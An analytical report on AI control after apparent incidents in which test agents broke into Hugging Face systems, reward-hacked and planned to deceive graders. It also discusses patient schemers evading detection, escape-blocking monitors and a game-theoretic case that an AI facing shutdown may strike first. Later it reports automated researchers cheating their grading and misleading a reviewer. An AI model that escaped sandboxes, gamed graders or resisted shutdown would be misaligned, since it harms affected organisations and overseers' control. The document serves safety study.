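Most of the agents were also running without their usual safeguards. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could cut agents' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The same reduction in July would have left about seven attackers instead of 700. Seven might still be enough to start such an attack, because a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first hole in Hugging Face's systems, but they would have had far fewer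 other agents to help them.

Even the records that exist are hard to read, because many are millions of tokens long. METR's investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but they weren't confident they would have caught one.

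The largest gap in the evidence concerns a model that waits. Suppose a model with a hidden goal attacks at one in every 100 opportunities. Across 1,000 runs that each offered an opportunity, investigators would almost certainly find at least one attack. If it attacked at only one opportunity in a million, they would find nothing 99.9% of the time, almost the same result as for a model with no hidden goal. Investigators have found no such attacks so far, which is good evidence against an impatient schemer but very little evidence against a patient one. Anthropic concedes that a model could in principle decide that it can't risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for months.

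The agents' written reasoning narrows this gap a little. In July they wrote openly about their cheating and their plans to deceive the grader, so a model like that would probably have written about a hidden goal too. A model better at keeping secrets might leave it out.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July. Five days later it halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, and locked the weights away. It has since blocked high-risk tests from reaching the internet, whether directly or through shared services, and put them behind two independent layers of network controls. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

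All three organisations also decided to monitor tests as they run. Anthropic paused its outside cyber tests and built a classifier to detect escape attempts. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and added a version of the classifier to that training, modified to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

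Another change is to make sure tasks are solvable, which gives the model a better honest option. Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm that a task has a solution before they run it, and to tell the model plainly what is off limits. AISI is adding similar checks.

Monitoring depends on people believing the alarms. Even before the July incidents, Anthropic had a system that flagged training tasks on which models could cheat, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed its warnings as false, and the flawed tasks stayed in training. The June evaluation carried on because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has tried to deal with this by making a pause the default. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and it expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

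In July, agents took about 30 hours to get from exposed credentials to running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, so a response within an hour would have been soon enough. In September, agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. To stop an attack that fast, a defence has to block the action without waiting for a person, as Anthropic's classifier does, and it has to recognise the attack the first time.

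## What could take the place of attacker cost in alignment?

A model has reason to attack when sv − d > u, where s is its chance of success, v is the value of success, d is the expected penalty, and u is the value of its best permitted option. A developer who can't deter the model by making its search for an attack take more resources can still change other terms. Training might lower v until the model has nothing to gain from an attack, and agreements might raise u. Stronger barriers, or an early search for holes, would lower s. Developers can also limit how much people lose when a defence fails, which the inequality leaves out because it covers only the model's gains and losses.

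### Removing the motive

Under Yudkowsky's "non-adversarial principle", developers should design an AI so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. They should first think about how to build an AI that wants its off-switch to exist, whereas a security engineer would start with how to guard the switch against the AI. Yudkowsky sees any such guard as only a fallback, like the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. If an AI tries to disable its switch, he thinks its developers should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed.

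The inequality shows why this is attractive. Since s can't exceed 1, sv − d can't exceed v. If even guaranteed success is worth less to the model than its best permitted option, the model has no reason to attack, however capable it becomes. A barrier or a monitor, by contrast, has to keep up with the model's abilities.

Nobody knows how to build such an AI reliably, and Yudkowsky treats this as a major open problem. A thorough search for ways to do almost any task will turn up some that the designers would hate. A robot can't fetch coffee if somebody switches it off, so a search for ways to get the coffee may also find ways to keep people away from the switch. If the developers forbid those, the same reasoning may lead to another workaround, such as a plan to build a second robot that has no switch.

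Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are far more optimistic. Their essay "AI is easy to control" puts the risk that AI will drive humanity extinct at about 1%, according to a reply by a much more pessimistic researcher, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). They argue that a developer has much more control over a network than an employer has over a person. An employer can only offer rewards and punishments and guess at what the employee is thinking, while a developer can run any number of controlled experiments on the same model, and training directly adjusts its weights to improve its behaviour. Belrose and Pope think a secret plan would rarely survive, because training would tend to repurpose the parts of the network that maintained it for more useful work.

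*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that there is a huge gap between having a network's weights and understanding what goes on inside it, and that research on reading networks is slow. Pope replied that the case for easy control had almost nothing to do with reading networks, since training can correct a network that nobody understands. He is right, but training corrects only what affects the score, so it puts little pressure on a network to drop a secret plan that barely lowers its performance.

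Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, likewise thinks training need not produce an adversary. He describes the aim as robust, reasonable compliance rather than love of humanity. Such compliance is a more modest goal for training.

Even if all three are right about hidden plots, a model can do serious damage without one. Reward hacking doesn't require a hostile motive, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to satisfy a grader. Direct control over the weights doesn't solve this, because the process that adjusts them also rewards the hack.

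An optimist can answer that reward hacking is at least easier to fix than a hidden goal. A model that cheats only to finish its task has no lasting reason to hide the cheating, and the July agents wrote openly about theirs. Developers can read the records, fix the grader and retrain the model. Reward hacking then looks more like an ordinary engineering problem, provided developers find the flawed tasks before a model trained on them does something irreversible.

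### Making cooperation pay

If training leaves a motive to attack in place, the developer might still offer the model a better option than attacking. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the legal case for this. It considers AI systems that can plan strategically, have goals that conflict with people's, and have some chance, but no certainty, of defeating humanity. Under present law, such an AI is its owner's property. The owner will usually want to switch it off or retrain it, because a replacement that shares more of the owner's goals is worth more. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to strike first, and people who foresee that have reason to strike before it does.

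Salib and Goldstein model the situation with these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

A human "attack" here includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans, so each side ends up with 1,000 when each could have had 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a different ordering of the payoffs would produce a different game.

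Threats don't help, because an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be needlessly switched off or reprogrammed would help only under narrow conditions. Suppose humans grant that right but still make the AI work for them. The AI would rather fight unless it gets more than 1,000 from obeying, and humans would rather leave it alone unless they get more than 3,000. Both sides can be satisfied only if there is more than 4,000 to divide. With 5,000, for example, humans could keep 3,500 and leave the AI 1,500. Humans also give something up for as long as they honour the right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will. If the AI is growing stronger, humans have a further reason to break their word while they still can.

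Salib and Goldstein therefore propose trade. They would give these systems some of the rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue over harm. People might give an AI computing power to use for its own ends in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Both sides gain from keeping the bargain because each values what it receives more than what it gives up. A contract not to destroy each other could not be enforced, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts can enforce small contracts, and the prospect of many more gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. An AI with property also has something to lose, so fines and other penalties can begin to deter it.

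Suppose trade adds T to the 3,000 that each side gets from peace. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields 5,000, so peace becomes the better choice once T exceeds 2,000. But if the other side attacks, fighting back still yields 1,000 and holding back nothing. In this simple version, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side wants peace only if it expects the other to keep it.

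T depends on how long the trade lasts. If trade is worth 100 a year to each side and has a 5% chance of ending in any year, it will last 20 years on average and add 2,000, which is just enough to break even. Over the year and a half that a typical model stays in public use, trade would add only 150. A deal with such a model would have to offer something that lasts beyond that time, such as money held in trust for its goals, and the model would have to believe that somebody will pay.

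A model has good reasons to doubt a developer's offer. The developer controls what the model sees and remembers, so the model can't independently check a bank balance or ask a lawyer. Developers also test models in invented situations all the time, and a real offer looks much like another test. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the instructions described real systems as simulated. Redwood Research's proposal to pay a misaligned model for revealing itself needs no new law, but the model would still have to believe the offer.

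A developer could make its promises to a model more believable by keeping one channel for real offers and never using it in tests, and by publicly paying out on small deals before it needs a large one. Legal rights for the model would go further because a court could enforce the promises, although a legislature could still repeal those rights. The developer also needs assurance that the model is telling the truth, since a model with no hidden goal might make one up if the developer pays for confessions. It should therefore pay only for evidence it can check.

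Another objection is that people may soon have nothing an AI wants to buy. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage. Suppose an AI's time is worth $1,000 an hour in research. If some bookkeeping would take the AI an hour, it gains by paying a person up to $1,000 to do it, even if the AI is a much better bookkeeper. This argument works as long as the AI can't easily get more computing power. If it can run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, it won't pay a person more than $5 for the same work.

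Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people. At the other extreme, an AI that people can simply switch off isn't in a position to bargain. Contracts would also do little about reward hacking, because a training process can't sign one and a model that cares only about finishing its current task has little use for property.

### Barriers that come with a proof

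An agreement leaves the holes open but gives the model a reason not to use them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes proving that certain holes don't exist. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI will stay within the specification as long as the world model is accurate. When certainty isn't possible, the proof may instead put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

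For example, suppose an AI runs the pumps that fill a town's water tank. The world model describes how quickly each pump raises the water, and the specification forbids an overflow. A separate circuit closes the inlet when the tank is 90% full, and the verifier proves that no sequence of commands from the AI can override the circuit. If the world model is right, the AI cannot cause an overflow, no matter how many times it tries.

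But the specification may be incomplete. If it doesn't mention the pressure in the pipes, an AI rewarded for filling the tank quickly could burst a pipe and still satisfy the specification. The proof rules out only the plans that the specification forbids, and a search for the highest score then picks the best remaining plan, which is Yudkowsky's "nearest unblocked strategy" again.

The world model may also be wrong. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that could let one program read another's secrets even if the software had no bugs. A proof about the software that assumed the processor was secure would not have covered them.

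Engineers can probably list most of what matters about a water tank. Doing the same for an AI that advises people or carries out research is much harder, because nobody can define mathematically everything that would count as harming people.

A proof can be useful even if it covers only part of the problem. Engineers can state exactly the property "this program cannot open a network connection", and a proof of it would have been valuable in July. People can also read a written specification and point out what is missing, even if they don't understand the AI it constrains. The AI may even write the proof itself, since a small and simple program can check it. Proofs therefore seem most promising for narrow jobs with a few well-understood ways to fail, and for containing a general-purpose model rather than covering everything it does.

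### Limiting the loss

The expected loss from a failure is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. A developer who can't be sure of the probability can reduce the damage by restricting what a failure can reach and keeping actions reversible. A bank might hold a model's payments for a day before sending them. A company might keep files for a month after a model deletes them, and copy a database before a model changes it.

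Reversible actions give people more time to notice a problem. AISI took three days to notice that its agents were misbehaving. That would be soon enough to cancel a payment held for a week, but too late to take back a message somebody has already read. Limits can also give a model less reason to try an attack, by leaving it very little to gain.

The limits have to apply to all copies of a model together. If each of 10,000 copies can spend $100 a day without approval, together they can spend $1 million a day. Since they share the same weights, they may well make the same mistake on the same day.

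Any barrier that confines a failure can have flaws. Mozilla tests Firefox's sandbox by assuming that an attacker already controls the process inside it, and lets its AI agents rewrite the code that runs there. The agents found that such a process could send any image to the browser's privileged part as wallpaper. If the software that decoded the image also had a flaw, an attacker could have used the image to escape the sandbox. A language model's failure can similarly escape confinement whenever a person acts on the model's answer or a computer runs its code.

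Closing off every such route would make the model useless, because companies want agents that send emails, approve orders and release software, and a week's delay may cost more than the work is worth. But much of what agents do, such as drafting code or analysing data, is easy to discard, so developers could reserve delays and human approval for the few actions that can't be undone.

But they would have to recognise those actions in advance. Reading a file can be harder to undo than deleting one, because a backup can restore a deleted file but nothing can make a thief forget what he has read. Small steps can also add up to a large loss. A company that lets AI run one department after another could reverse each decision at first, but might eventually have nobody left who knows how to do the work.

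### Finding the holes first

Mozilla hopes to find every defect in Firefox with AI, which would more directly lower an attack's chance of success. This hope depends on how people build browsers. Mozilla says Firefox is modular so that people can reason about its correctness, and calls it "complex, but not arbitrarily complex".

For example, Mozilla's AI agents found a Firefox bug that automated testing had missed for years. Firefox stored a number describing a web table's layout in 16 bits, so a table with more than 65,535 rows could make the number overflow. Once Mozilla had a small test page that triggered the bug, an engineer could trace the cause, change the code and run the page again to confirm that the bug was gone. The agents can also use this kind of test to throw out their own false alarms.

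Nobody designs the inside of a trained network in this way. If a model flatters its users, engineers can't normally point to a line of code responsible, because the behaviour comes from many weights that also contribute to other behaviour. No design document specifies what each weight should be, so it is hard to say which are wrong. The usual fix is more training, which may change how the model behaves elsewhere.

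Knowing that the number of possible inputs is finite doesn't help much by itself. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, more than any amount of computing could test. A browser also accepts more possible pages than anyone could test, but one repair to the table code fixes every page that would have triggered the bug. Mozilla's argument holds only if there is a manageable number of causes and a way to remove each one for good. Researchers can't yet show that either condition holds for a trained network.

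The argument transfers to much of what surrounds a model, because sandboxes, package stores and many graders are ordinary software. The holes that OpenAI's agents used in July were in software of this kind, and developers can use AI to look for such holes before a test begins. But a grader that is itself a trained model has the same problem as the model it grades.

### Automated repair of trained models

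Although nobody can list a network's defects, researchers can measure some kinds of bad behaviour and train against them. AI agents can now do much of that work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

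A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. Its agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure, one kind at a time, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the model. The agents could build on one another's results.

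The rules forbade training the model on test questions or on answers from a stronger model such as Claude. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the new training closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

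These are the best results that passed a check on the model's general abilities:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
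| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

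The improvements also carried over to tests that the agents had not worked on. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that Chen and colleagues had kept hidden. It usually also beat the untrained model in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and then judges the response. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour rather than just learning to pass particular tests.

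The comparison with people is less convincing. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the failures from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85%, an average of the best results from several runs, with 20% for the average human proposal. It also says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

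The agents' main advantage is price. Each one cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips they used for training. The study paid researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

The check on general abilities was weak because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and all of those drops passed the check. The study therefore shows that the repairs didn't ruin the models, but it doesn't show that they left general abilities intact.

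The repairs also didn't eliminate the failures. The agents closed about two-thirds of the gap, which is comparable to training that cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 30% to 10%. An attacker who keeps trying at random would then need ten attempts on average instead of three or four. That added friction gives little protection against someone who can retry freely. Fixing the table bug in Firefox, by contrast, stops that attack however often someone tries it.

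In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap on all ten failures together, compared with 72% for the released model. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. But this time Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was not an independent test. The result doesn't show that such a short procedure could replace the rest of Anthropic's training.

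The automated researchers also looked for flaws in their own grading. A second monitor, which read their records afterwards, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the methods the study reported came from this cheating. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of it because such plans still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's reasoning, and warns that this may not be true of future models.

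Most importantly, agents can only reduce failures that somebody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only after days of work. The safety benchmarks averaged about 200 examples each. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of that size will show no misbehavior 98% of the time, and the agents will have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.
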